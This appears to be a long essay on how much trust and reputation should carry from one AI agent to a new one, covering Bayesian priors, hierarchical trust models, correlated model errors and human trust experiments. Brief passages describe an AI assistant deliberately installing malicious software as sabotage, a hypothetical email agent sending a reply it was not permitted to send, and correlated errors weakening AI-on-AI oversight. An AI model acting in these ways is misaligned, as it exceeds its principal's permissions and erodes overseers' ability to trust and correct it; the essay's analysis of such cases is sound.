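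References help most at the start. Huynh and colleagues simulated a market with 100 providers and 500 consumers. Consumers that relied on direct experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than consumers with access to references did after five. But the simulation assumed that everyone was honest, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They also expect references to overstate an agent's quality, because the agent chooses which ones to show.

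The four separate values are probably more useful than the total to a user deciding how many drafts to read. A total of 0.8 could come from two hundred messages that she checked herself or from five references that a developer selected, and she might reasonably let the agent send messages without her review in the first case but not the second.

### What the counts can hide

An approval may be weak evidence that a draft is good. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a finding that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers and sellers tended to return each other's ratings. The email agent's user doesn't have to fear retaliation, but she may approve bad drafts because she is in a hurry. Suppose she rejects two of twenty drafts and notices only one in four bad ones. Then about eight of the twenty were probably bad, and the agent's true reliability is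 near 0.6 instead of 0.83. She would learn more by closely reading a few randomly chosen drafts than by approving hundreds more in a hurry.

The record also becomes less complete once she stops approving messages, because she then hears about failures mainly when a customer complains. If she counts every silence as a success, the estimate will rise whether or not the messages are any good.

Easy tasks inflate the count even when the user reads carefully. If an agent gets 99% of acknowledgements right but only 60% of replies to complaints, and nine messages in ten are acknowledgements, its overall success rate is 95%. That greatly overstates its chance of getting the next complaint right. Separate action classes solve this only if the user separates the easy messages from the hard ones, and she may not know which are hard for the agent until it gets some wrong.

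The formula also treats outcomes as independent, like coin tosses. Twenty replies might be four near-identical confirmations to each of five customers. If the user learns no more from each group of four than from a single message, she effectively has five observations, and with 90% approval her interval is more than 0.5 wide instead of 0.29. Failures also cluster. If the email agent does have trouble with Portuguese, she would not have learned this from hundreds of good replies in English.

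## How much does one agent's record say about a new agent?

Until the invoice agent has a track record, its user can judge it only by her prior. She decides how far to transfer trust by choosing how many of the email agent's successes and failures to include in that prior.

### Discounting the old record

Suppose the email agent's record consists of 98 clean actions and 2 failures. The user can count each of these as a fraction w of an observation of the invoice agent, with w between 0 and 1. If she starts from Beta(1, 1), her prior for the invoice agent is

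Beta(1 + 98w, 1 + 2w).

A user who transfers trust fully acts as if w were 1, and one who starts fresh acts as if w were 0. Suppose the invoice agent fails in 2 of its first 10 actions.

| Weight w | Prior | Estimate before the first action | Estimate after 8 successes and 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(99, 3) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | Beta(10.8, 1.2) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

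Two failures in ten ought to worry her, because an agent that really was 98% reliable would do that badly only about one time in sixty. With full weight, her estimate hardly moves, because the 100 borrowed observations outweigh the 10 from the new agent. If the invoice agent gets only 80% of its actions right, she would typically have to watch about 250 of them before her estimate fell to 0.85, and by then it would have failed about 50 times. With w at 0.1, she would typically have to watch only a dozen actions for her estimate to fall that far.

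Giving the old record no weight also has a drawback. It starts the estimate at 0.5, which is far too low for a product that a competent developer sells. Even two failures in ten actions would raise it. But ignoring the record adds less work than one might expect. With w = 0, the invoice agent needs 18 clean actions in a row to bring the estimate to 0.95. With w = 0.1, it needs 12, so using the email agent's record saves the user from reading six drafts.

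### What should set the weight

The 0.1 in the table is a guess. A *hierarchical model* replaces it with an assumption about how much agents differ. At the upper level of the model, each agent's true reliability follows the distribution Beta(mk, (1 − m)k), where m is the mean reliability and k, the *concentration*, describes how tightly agents' reliabilities cluster around m. At the lower level, each agent succeeds or fails according to its own reliability.

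A high k means that agents are alike. If m is 0.9, an agent's reliability typically lies about three percentage points from the mean when k is 100, nine points when k is 10, and seventeen points when k is 2.

If the user knew m and k, her prior for the invoice agent would be Beta(mk, (1 − m)k), which is as strong as k observations. The email agent's record would add nothing, since it only helps her estimate m and k. She doesn't know them, so her prior should be weaker, and the email agent's record can give it the strength of at most about k observations, however long that record is. A million good replies would establish the email agent's reliability very precisely but wouldn't show how far the invoice agent differs from it. With only one predecessor, the limit is probably nearer half of k, because the predecessor may be better or worse than average.

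A fixed percentage is therefore the wrong kind of discount. Ten percent of 100 actions is 10 observations, which is sensible if k is around 10 or 20. But ten percent of 10,000 actions is 1,000 observations, and the user would again ignore the new agent's early failures. The weight should shrink as the old record grows, so that the number of borrowed observations levels off.

One predecessor's record isn't enough to estimate k. The email agent would have a 98% record if every agent were about 98% reliable, but it could also have one if agents ranged from useless to perfect and she happened to get a good one. To tell these cases apart, she has to compare the records of several agents, which is possible for a company that runs twenty but not for a person who has only ever had one.

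Safety engineers have the same problem when a plant replaces old control software. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how the nuclear industry has used two-level models of this sort. They object that an assessor has to put a probability on every possible relationship between the systems and show that the systems are similar enough to compare, which is often hard for software. They expect one predecessor alone to give only weak support.

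Their alternative begins with the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system fails with probability p, the expected failure rate of the new one could be as high as

1 − c(1 − p).

For the email agent, p is about 0.02. If the user is 90% sure that the invoice agent is no worse, the bound is nearly 0.12. This is very pessimistic because it assumes a worse agent would fail every time. Still, 0.10 of the bound comes from the user's 10% doubt, so measuring the email agent's failure rate more precisely would barely lower it.

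Littlewood and colleagues also find that even an assessor who is certain the new system is better should not reuse the old system's reliability distribution as the new one's prior, because its predictions after testing are too optimistic. For example, suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the old agent fails 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it has a gross flaw and fails 50% of the time. Ten actions without a failure would practically rule out the flaw, leaving an expected failure rate of 1%. The same odds apply to the new agent, except that its flaw would make it fail only 10% of the time, so it is at least as good in both cases. But this milder flaw is harder to detect, so ten actions without a failure no longer rule it out, and the expected failure rate after them is about 1.4%.

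### HABIT: learning from several agents at once

Researchers who study trust between software agents have built hierarchical models that do the estimating automatically. The best-developed is HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust), which Teacy, Jennings and colleagues introduced in 2008 in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour*. *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes the model more fully and reports a test on real data.

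HABIT's lower layer holds a separate model for each pair of truster and trusted agent, much like the separate counts that the user keeps for each of her agents. The upper layer describes how the behaviour of different agents is related, so HABIT can use observed agents to predict the behaviour of one that nobody has observed. Agents with longer records influence the prediction more, but as the newcomer's own record grows, it gradually comes to matter more than theirs.

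The upper layer can treat agents as scattered around an average, as the model with m and k does. It can instead use a *Dirichlet process*, which assumes that a newcomer either behaves exactly like some agent already observed or is unlike all of them. The model then weights each earlier agent by how well that agent's record fits what the newcomer has done so far.

This second version handles the invoice agent's bad start fairly well. Suppose the user initially gives a 50% probability that the invoice agent is just like the email agent. After 2 failures in 10 actions, that probability drops to about 28%, and the estimate of the invoice agent's reliability is 0.81. The old record loses influence as soon as the new agent stops resembling the old one, whereas with a fixed weight it would count just as much after the failures as before.

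Teacy and colleagues tested HABIT in simulations where a program had to predict the value of dealing with an agent it had never met. In one set, the program's only evidence was its own experience with other agents from the same group, for instance 7 or 20 of them. The researchers varied the number of observations per agent and how similar the agents were. All the versions of HABIT predicted better than a baseline that ignored the evidence when the evidence showed that agents behaved alike, and no worse than the baseline when it showed no similarity. A rival model, BLADE, could not learn from group behaviour and only matched the baseline. Across all the simulations, including those that also supplied third-party reports, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE, measured by average error.

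To test HABIT on real data, Teacy and colleagues recorded the response times of 50 news web servers around the world every minute for three to four days. HABIT predicted an unfamiliar server's speed better when it had data on other servers. For the version that assumes agents vary around an average, reports about that particular server helped more, as one would expect, since group behaviour shows only what servers are like in general. That version also needed observations of at least five servers to improve on its default guess, and most people choosing a second AI agent have information on fewer than five agents.

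Using other agents' records carries some risk, even with HABIT. A user who sets w to 1 assumes in advance that the agents are similar. Teacy and colleagues note that group evidence can make predictions worse if this assumption is built in and the agents are not similar.

They also consider agents that misbehave and then return under a new name. An earlier proposal was to give every newcomer the lowest possible rating, which removes the incentive to change names but penalises honest newcomers. HABIT can instead put newcomers into a group of their own and learn how reliable newcomers have generally been. The same idea may be useful to someone with a new AI agent. The email agent's first 100 actions are probably a better guide than its latest 100 to what the invoice agent will do next week, because the latest 100 came after months of corrections to the email agent's instructions.

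### Judging a newcomer by its visible features

Grouping agents helps only if the features that define the groups help predict behaviour. In 2010 Christopher Burnett, Timothy Norman and Katia Sycara proposed that software should learn which visible features go with good behaviour, so that nobody has to decide this in advance. As Teacy and colleagues describe the method, each agent has a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it holds a certain qualification or belongs to a certain organisation. A regression relates these features to the trust values of agents that the truster has already observed, and then supplies a starting value for a stranger with the same features.

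The researchers call these learned generalisations *stereotypes*. In a later paper, *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013), Burnett, Norman and Sycara also have agents share their stereotypes with one another. They find that stereotypes can complement existing trust models where experience and reputation are scarce, and can help an agent detect unwanted bias in others' reports.

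For the user with the invoices, the features might be the underlying model, the developer, a security certificate and the number of other customers. Suppose she has tried four agents, and the two that did well both had the certificate. A regression would attribute their success to the certificate, although they may have had easier work. Teacy and colleagues criticise the 2010 method for learning from every agent the truster has observed at least once, without considering how many observations each opinion is based on. The starting value therefore has no measure of uncertainty, and with little data the method can prejudge a new agent with too much confidence.

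A feature can also stop indicating a good agent once people rely on it. If users give certified agents more freedom, developers of poor agents have a reason to get certified. Stereotypes may also discourage good behaviour. Şensoy (2014) modelled the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, and found that one player's stereotypical bias can give others an incentive to defect. An AI agent may not respond to such incentives, but its developer might. If customers will check every draft from a small company's agent however good it is, the company gains less by improving it.

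### Which shared features matter for AI agents

The invoice agent and the email agent could share a model, a harness, a developer or a type of task. Recent measurements suggest that the model, which many people would look at first, is a weaker guide than it seems.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. They calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. On the nine benchmarks they examined individually, rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, scored between 0.935 and 0.994 for new tasks of the same kind. Rankings of the models alone, which are meant to hold across harnesses, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. So if the email agent's model outperformed its rivals in one harness, that may be poor evidence that it will do so in another.

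Results from different harnesses agreed much less on some kinds of work than on others. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two harnesses' results would agree for the same models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where they browse websites. The Online-Mind2Web data included only two harnesses, so the true value there could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

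Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. This is the same kind of limit that k puts on a long record. Watching a model in one harness for longer measures that combination more precisely, but gives hardly any information about how the model would do in a different harness.

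These figures describe rankings, but a user deciding how many drafts to read cares about failure rates. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so failure rates probably carry over even less well than rankings do.

The data didn't show whether the model or the harness matters more overall, but the harness probably had more influence on which particular tasks an agent solved (84% probability). A user who puts a new model into the email agent's old harness therefore keeps an important part of the old agent. Moving the old model into a new harness loses that part, even if the product page names the same model.

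The developer's name may tell her less than either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times to see whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. They also reworded instructions, injected technical faults and asked agents how confident they were. The leading models of all three companies had similar reliability scores, so a user choosing among these companies has little reason to favour the one that made her email agent. The similarity may not hold for other developers, since these three are among the richest AI companies in the world.

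She also can't assume that a newer and more capable model will be more dependable. The models in that test were released over about two years, up to mid-2026, and accuracy rose a great deal while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on a benchmark of customer-service conversations and hardly at all on one of general research tasks, so an improvement in one kind of work may not appear in another. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and results with others could differ.

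In the customer-service tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but the most common violation for every model was getting charges or refunds wrong. An email agent that only acknowledges documents has no chance to make that mistake, so its record contains no evidence about whether a new agent would make it when handling invoices.

It is therefore safest to assume that the old record counts mainly for the action classes the two agents share. The email agent's replies are some evidence about the invoice agent's polite reminders, but very little about its arithmetic. With records from several agents that had done both jobs, a user could measure how closely performance in the two areas is related instead of assuming it. HABIT can be used for this by treating each agent's work in the two areas as though two observers had reported on it.

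### Shared models, shared failures

When two agents do run on the same model, the old agent's record is better evidence about the new one, but the two are also more likely to fail on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60% in a set of 71 models, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% in another set of 349 models, where random picking would give about 13%. Two closely related Llama models, from Meta, picked the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

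Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. But switching developers gave less protection than one might hope, because more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is a likely reason. (The models may also have seen the answers to some of the questions in training.)

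All three studies tested answers to questions, and agents that take many steps with different tools may differ more from one another. Still, the user should not count on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the email agent checks the invoice agent's work, and each would miss 5% of errors. Both would miss one error in 400 if their misses were independent, but about one in 38 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

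Two agents can have trouble with the same difficult cases even if one fails twice as often, so the correlations do not justify using the email agent's success rate as the prior for the invoice agent. What she knows about the email agent's failures is still worth carrying over. If the email agent confuses time zones and the invoice agent runs on the same model, the invoice agent's first test should probably include a payment due at midnight in another country.

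The correlations also affect how she can estimate k. Five agents that run on the same model are not five independent examples of agents. If all five do well, she has learned that this model works well in several harnesses and jobs, but she still has little basis for predicting how an agent that runs on a different model will do.

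## Do people and AI agents carry trust from one agent to another?

The invoice agent's user will start with some expectation of it, probably without consciously deciding how much the email agent's record should count. Experiments suggest that this expectation will depend partly on her recent experience with other AI, whether or not that experience is relevant. Most of these experiments test one system on a new task or several systems side by side, so they provide much less evidence about what happens when one agent takes over from another.

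### The same AI on a new task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people an AI assistant to help with three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task. In every round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

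People carried part of their estimates from each task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, if one user thinks her agent is right about email 95% of the time and another thinks 75%, the first user's starting estimate for invoices would be 6 to 8 points higher.

Temperament explains some of the differences in people's starting estimates. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher, before they had seen the AI do anything on that task. This disposition is close to what Faulkner means by "A is trusting", which names no particular B. But temperament can't be the whole explanation, because the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimates on the next, and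 the tasks came in random order.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. The participants didn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracy levels separately, and they could reasonably guess that an AI that does well at one task will do fairly well at another. Giving the earlier experience about a third of its full weight was a mistake with this AI, but it isn't a foolish policy for an AI that a person has just met.

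Within each task, people in the experiment moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the user starts with a Beta(9, 1) belief about the invoice agent, meaning she expects it to be right 90% of the time, and it then fails in 5 of its first 10 actions. Her estimate should fall to 70%, but if she moved it only half as far, it would still be about 80%. People were also more willing to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate, so an estimate that starts too high and falls too slowly would probably lead to too little checking.

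People's trust in a robot carries over more between similar tasks than between dissimilar ones. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019), 32 people watched a robot succeed or fail at two household tasks, and rated their trust in it for three other tasks before and after. On a seven-point scale, their final trust in the robot for a task of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched. For a different kind of task, such as finding its way across a room, the difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot still changed people's trust a little for these different tasks. Seeing it succeed at a household task also made people trust it more readily with easier tasks than with harder ones.

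Soh and colleagues found much the same with a self-driving car in virtual reality. But they ran the two experiments separately, so the results don't show whether people who came to trust the robot would have extended any of that trust to the car.

### Several aids side by side

Researchers in aviation and industry have studied people who supervise several automated aids at once. People show *component-specific trust* if they judge each aid on its own performance, and *system-wide trust* if one aid's failures also lower their trust in the others.

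Early experiments found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work from the 1990s by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people could lose trust in it while continuing to trust the other two.

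Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009), people flew a simulated drone while two automated aids watched gauges for faults. When one aid was unreliable, participants tended to treat the two as a unit, although the other never made a mistake. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) raised the number of gauges to eight. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were perfect, but people depended less on the perfect ones too, as measured by what they did when an aid raised an alarm and when it stayed silent. False alarms from the unreliable aid reduced dependence on the perfect ones more than missed faults did. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson,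 2026) found a similar effect with two drones, where an unreliable one reduced people's trust in a perfect one and their use of it.

This spread is hard to prevent. Lopez and colleagues describe one experiment that gave people feedback on each component's performance. The feedback stopped people from trusting all the components equally, but the bad one still lowered their trust in the others. In another experiment, four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, and people still judged them as a group.

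Lopez and colleagues gave the components separate identities. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds, but the living-room lights failed 40% of the time over the next 48.

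With four assistants, trust in the living-room system fell from 45 to 24 on a scale of 0 to 100, and trust in the other three rooms' systems hardly changed. With one assistant, trust in the living-room system fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the others rose from about 46 to about 65. The failing system may have made the others look better by comparison, or students may have been too sceptical at first and gradually noticed that the other three always worked. Separate identities therefore kept trust specific to each system, but they did not protect the working systems from distrust, because distrust did not spread to them even with one assistant. The number of assistants made no significant difference to how often students used each system, so the evidence that design can keep trust specific is stronger for what people report than for what they do.

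The students could work at their own pace and make mistakes without consequences, which pilots often can't. Lopez and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads and time pressure in the aviation studies may have pushed people towards system-wide trust. Experience may also matter. Lee and Moray's participants worked over several days, while most later studies gave people an hour or less. Someone who has used an email agent for months may be better at separating its faults from the invoice agent's, if she has time to do so.

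System-wide trust was a mistake in these experiments because the researchers had made the aids independent. Agents that share a model aren't independent, so if a user's email and invoice agents share one and the email agent fails, she would be right to check the invoice agent more closely for a while.

### From one AI to AI in general

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied algorithms that, unlike the aids on an aircraft, don't belong to one system. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, it found that poor performance by one algorithm puts people off other, unrelated algorithms. The proposed explanation is that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which affects their attitude to every AI they might work with.

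Blame spreads in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about either an AI assistant or a human one. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software at work, to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to behave immorally.

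In the first experiment, with 720 people, blame spread to both chatbot assistants and human assistants. Readers of the bad story rated chatbot assistants at 3.93, against 2.74 among readers of the neutral one. For human assistants the ratings were 3.49 and 2.67, and the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The bad story raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 but barely changed the rating of humans (4.15 against 4.05).

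People therefore generalised blame more across AIs than across humans in only one of the two experiments, the one with the broader groups. "All humans" includes the reader's friends and family, so unsurprisingly one bad assistant did little to change opinions of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues think people see AIs as much more alike than humans. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

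The story was also about sabotage, and people may react differently to an honest mistake. D'Cruz suggests that doubts about goodwill spread further than doubts about competence, so we would expect mistakes to spread less distrust. But distrust can spread after mistakes too. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 earlier experiments, with over 3,000 participants, about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's failure affected people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human's failure affected their opinion of other humans.

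If these results hold outside the laboratory, the invoice agent may start at a disadvantage because of something a different company's chatbot did last week. Its developer could do little about that, and the user might not notice the effect on her.

### What Claude Code's users did

Experiments last about an hour, and most participants have nothing at stake. Usage data from a real product avoids both problems, though it is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

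The experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every step in advance seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also have been giving it harder work.

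Some of the rise in automatic approval probably reflects earned trust, but some may have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may always have wanted the agent to work more independently but taken a while to change the setting. People who never came to trust it may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval among those who remained.

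People who approve each action by hand don't necessarily check much, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one ordinary request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for automatic review, which caught 89% of the same commands. Still, the result suggests that some users give up very little checking when they switch to automatic approval.

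The figure that bears most directly on a change of model is the length of the longest turns. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and early January 2026. Anthropic released new models during this period, and the increase was smooth across the releases. (The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.)

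Anthropic takes the smooth trend as evidence that better models weren't the only cause, since otherwise the line should have jumped at each release. The trend also has some bearing on whether trust transfers. If the heaviest users had started over with every new model, one might expect the longest turns to have shortened after each release, and there is no sign that they did. The simplest reading is that these users carried on much as before.

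That is weaker evidence than it sounds that they *trusted* the new models. An approval setting can stay in place when the model changes, so a user could give a new model the old one's freedom without deciding to. People may also have watched a new model more closely, but its ability to work for longer without help could have hidden their caution. And one turn in a thousand may come from a small group of enthusiasts. To separate these possibilities, Anthropic would have to compare the same users' approvals and interruptions just before and after a model change, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

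Newer data will be less informative about trust because, since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in a mode where software reviews the agent's actions, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

### When AI agents do the trusting

AI agents can also carry trust from one agent to another, since an email agent that passes work to a helper has to decide how much of that work to check. The experiment in *Trust Between AI Agents*, by Yujiao Chen, comes closest to testing this. Four agents have to assemble a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows the answer to only one of four puzzles. An agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong password is out of the game, but if nobody submits a password, the game removes an agent at random. Skipping a check saves a coin and time, but the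 agent then has to trust its teammate's answer.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth is a script, so Chen could decide when it would fail. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, memory and a reliable fourth agent | Share of checks aimed at the fourth agent, no memory | Same share after it failed once, in the first game |
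|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 26% | 22% |

In the second and third columns, checking falls by roughly 60–85% for the four more capable models. These columns cover checks of all the teammates, and all of them had been reliable, so the fall doesn't show that trust in one agent spread to the others.

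After a single early failure, the models differed in roughly the way people do. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the fourth agent, the one that had failed, which resembles component-specific trust. The two Claude models didn't single it out, and Chen describes them as rechecking the whole team. That description fits Opus, whose checks rose from 1.3 to 2.1 per game and went to the fourth agent no more often than chance. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether or not the fourth agent had failed at the start, so one early failure seems to have had little effect on it.

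The models also differed less when the fourth agent failed in the first two games. Opus and Sonnet then directed over half of their checks at that agent. Rechecking everyone after one failure may be sensible because the agents couldn't be sure who was at fault. They never saw a wrong answer directly and had to infer it from conflicts between teammates or from a password that didn't work. With only 5 to 10 runs in each condition, small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

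No new agent joined the team, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had learned to trust one teammate would check that teammate's replacement less. Chen could easily test this by replacing the fourth agent halfway through, telling the others, and counting their checks in the next game.

The results do raise a problem with replacing the agent that does the trusting. In the game, an agent's trust depended on a running summary it carried between games, and without that summary the same model checked its teammates as if they were strangers. If the user copies the email agent's notes to the invoice agent, and the notes include remarks on which helpers are dependable, the invoice agent may check those helpers less from the start, even though it has never worked with them.

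### Replacing an agent

Research on updating a familiar AI comes closest to the user's choice about replacing an agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats a person's trust in an AI adviser as a mental model of which cases it gets right. People build this model over many interactions, and it may no longer fit after an update. Suppose the email agent makes an error in one message in ten, always about a time, and the user catches every error by checking all messages that mention a time. A new model makes errors in one message in twenty, but they can be about anything. If she keeps checking the same kind of messages, more errors will reach her customers than before, even though the new model makes half as many.

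This is a problem of carrying over the wrong details, and it doesn't show how much trust people carry over in total. A simple experiment could measure that directly. People would work with one agent until they had largely stopped checking it. Researchers would then replace the agent, telling some participants that the replacement was a new version of the old one and others that it came from a different company, and count how many of its first drafts each group read. No such experiment seems to have been published.

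Existing results are better evidence of how distrust spreads between agents than of how trust does. Nearly all the experiments with separate systems begin with a failure and measure how far the loss of trust spreads. The clearest evidence that good performance raises expectations comes from Biswas and colleagues and from Soh and colleagues, but their participants judged the same AI or robot on a new task. A good agent could plausibly raise trust in its successor too, particularly if the two share a name, but that is an extrapolation.

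Most of the participants were also using systems that gave advice or did small jobs on request. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that an agent that sends email or changes files raises the further question of whether it should have acted at all. The user may easily believe that the invoice agent will write as well as the email agent did. Experiments with advisers can't show whether she would also assume that it will leave a customer alone when it should.

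## How does an explicit grant differ from an inherited reputation?

Suppose thousands of other customers are happy with the email agent, and the invoice agent comes from the same developer and runs on the same model. The invoice agent then inherits a good reputation before anyone has used it. That reputation is a reason to expect good work, but only an explicit grant from the user permits the agent to send anything.

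### A decision and a prediction

| | Grant | Inherited reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | A principal's decision | Other people's experience with similar agents |
| What it settles | What the agent may do | What the agent will probably do |
| What can be wrong with it | It can be unwise | It can be inaccurate |
| How it ends | The principal revokes it, or it expires | New evidence outweighs it |
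| Who answers for it | Whoever made it | Usually nobody |

An explicit grant can't be false, because it creates a permission instead of describing the agent. If a user permits an incompetent agent to send reminders, the choice may be foolish, but the agent has permission to send them. A reputation describes the agent, so it can be false, as when an incompetent agent has excellent reviews.

A grant and a reputation also end independently. If she reads that the invoice agent has been putting wrong totals in other people's reminders, its reputation has fallen, but it is still allowed to send hers until she changes the setting. If she revokes the permission because she has hired a bookkeeper, the agent is no longer allowed to send reminders for her, but its reputation is unchanged.

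The business owner is responsible for the explicit grant because she could have refused it. The customers who praised the email agent made no decision about her business, and most of them have never heard of the invoice agent.

### Permission without a record, and a record without permission

Suppose the user installs the invoice agent the day before a two-week trip. She permits it to remind existing customers about unpaid invoices under $500 until she returns. The agent has no record with her. If she starts from a Beta(2, 2) prior, her estimate of the probability that its first reminder will be acceptable stays at 0.5 after she makes the grant, because her own permission isn't evidence. The grant may still be sensible, since a clumsy reminder about $200 does little harm and two weeks of late payments might do more. If the agent sends a clumsy reminder, it has performed badly but stayed within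 its authority.

The email agent is in the opposite position with complaints. Suppose the user has carefully read and approved its last 200 answers to complaints, but has never let it send one without asking. One evening it sends an answer without asking, and the answer is perfect. She would have approved it, but the agent still did something it was not allowed to do.

She has also learned that the agent doesn't always keep to its limits, which the 200 approvals couldn't show because they were evidence only that it writes good answers. A scheme that counts only good and bad messages would record the unauthorised answer as the 201st success. She therefore needs a separate count of how often the agent stays within its permissions, and one breach probably matters more than one bad draft.

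### Public reputation and private thresholds

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, make a similar separation. They are planning for markets in which AI agents hand tasks to people and to other agents, often ones they have never dealt with. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the context. Whoever hands over a task sets that threshold. (Elsewhere in the paper they define trust as a degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended. A belief isn't a threshold, but the two fit together, since the person can compare the belief with what the task requires.)

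Suppose the public history shows that 95% of an agent's reminders are acceptable. If the email agent's user loses an hour to each bad message, she needs about 98%, so 95% is too low for her. Another user, who can fix a bad reminder in ten minutes, needs only about 90%. Both users can believe the same public history and reasonably make different grants.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest three ways to record reputation. A tamper-proof ledger could list an agent's completed tasks, other agents could issue signed credentials for particular skills, or a score could reflect how the agent works, including whether it follows safety rules. The email agent's unauthorised answer would count against it only if the record covered rule-following.

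They would then match permissions to the stakes. An agent can have standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task requires it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

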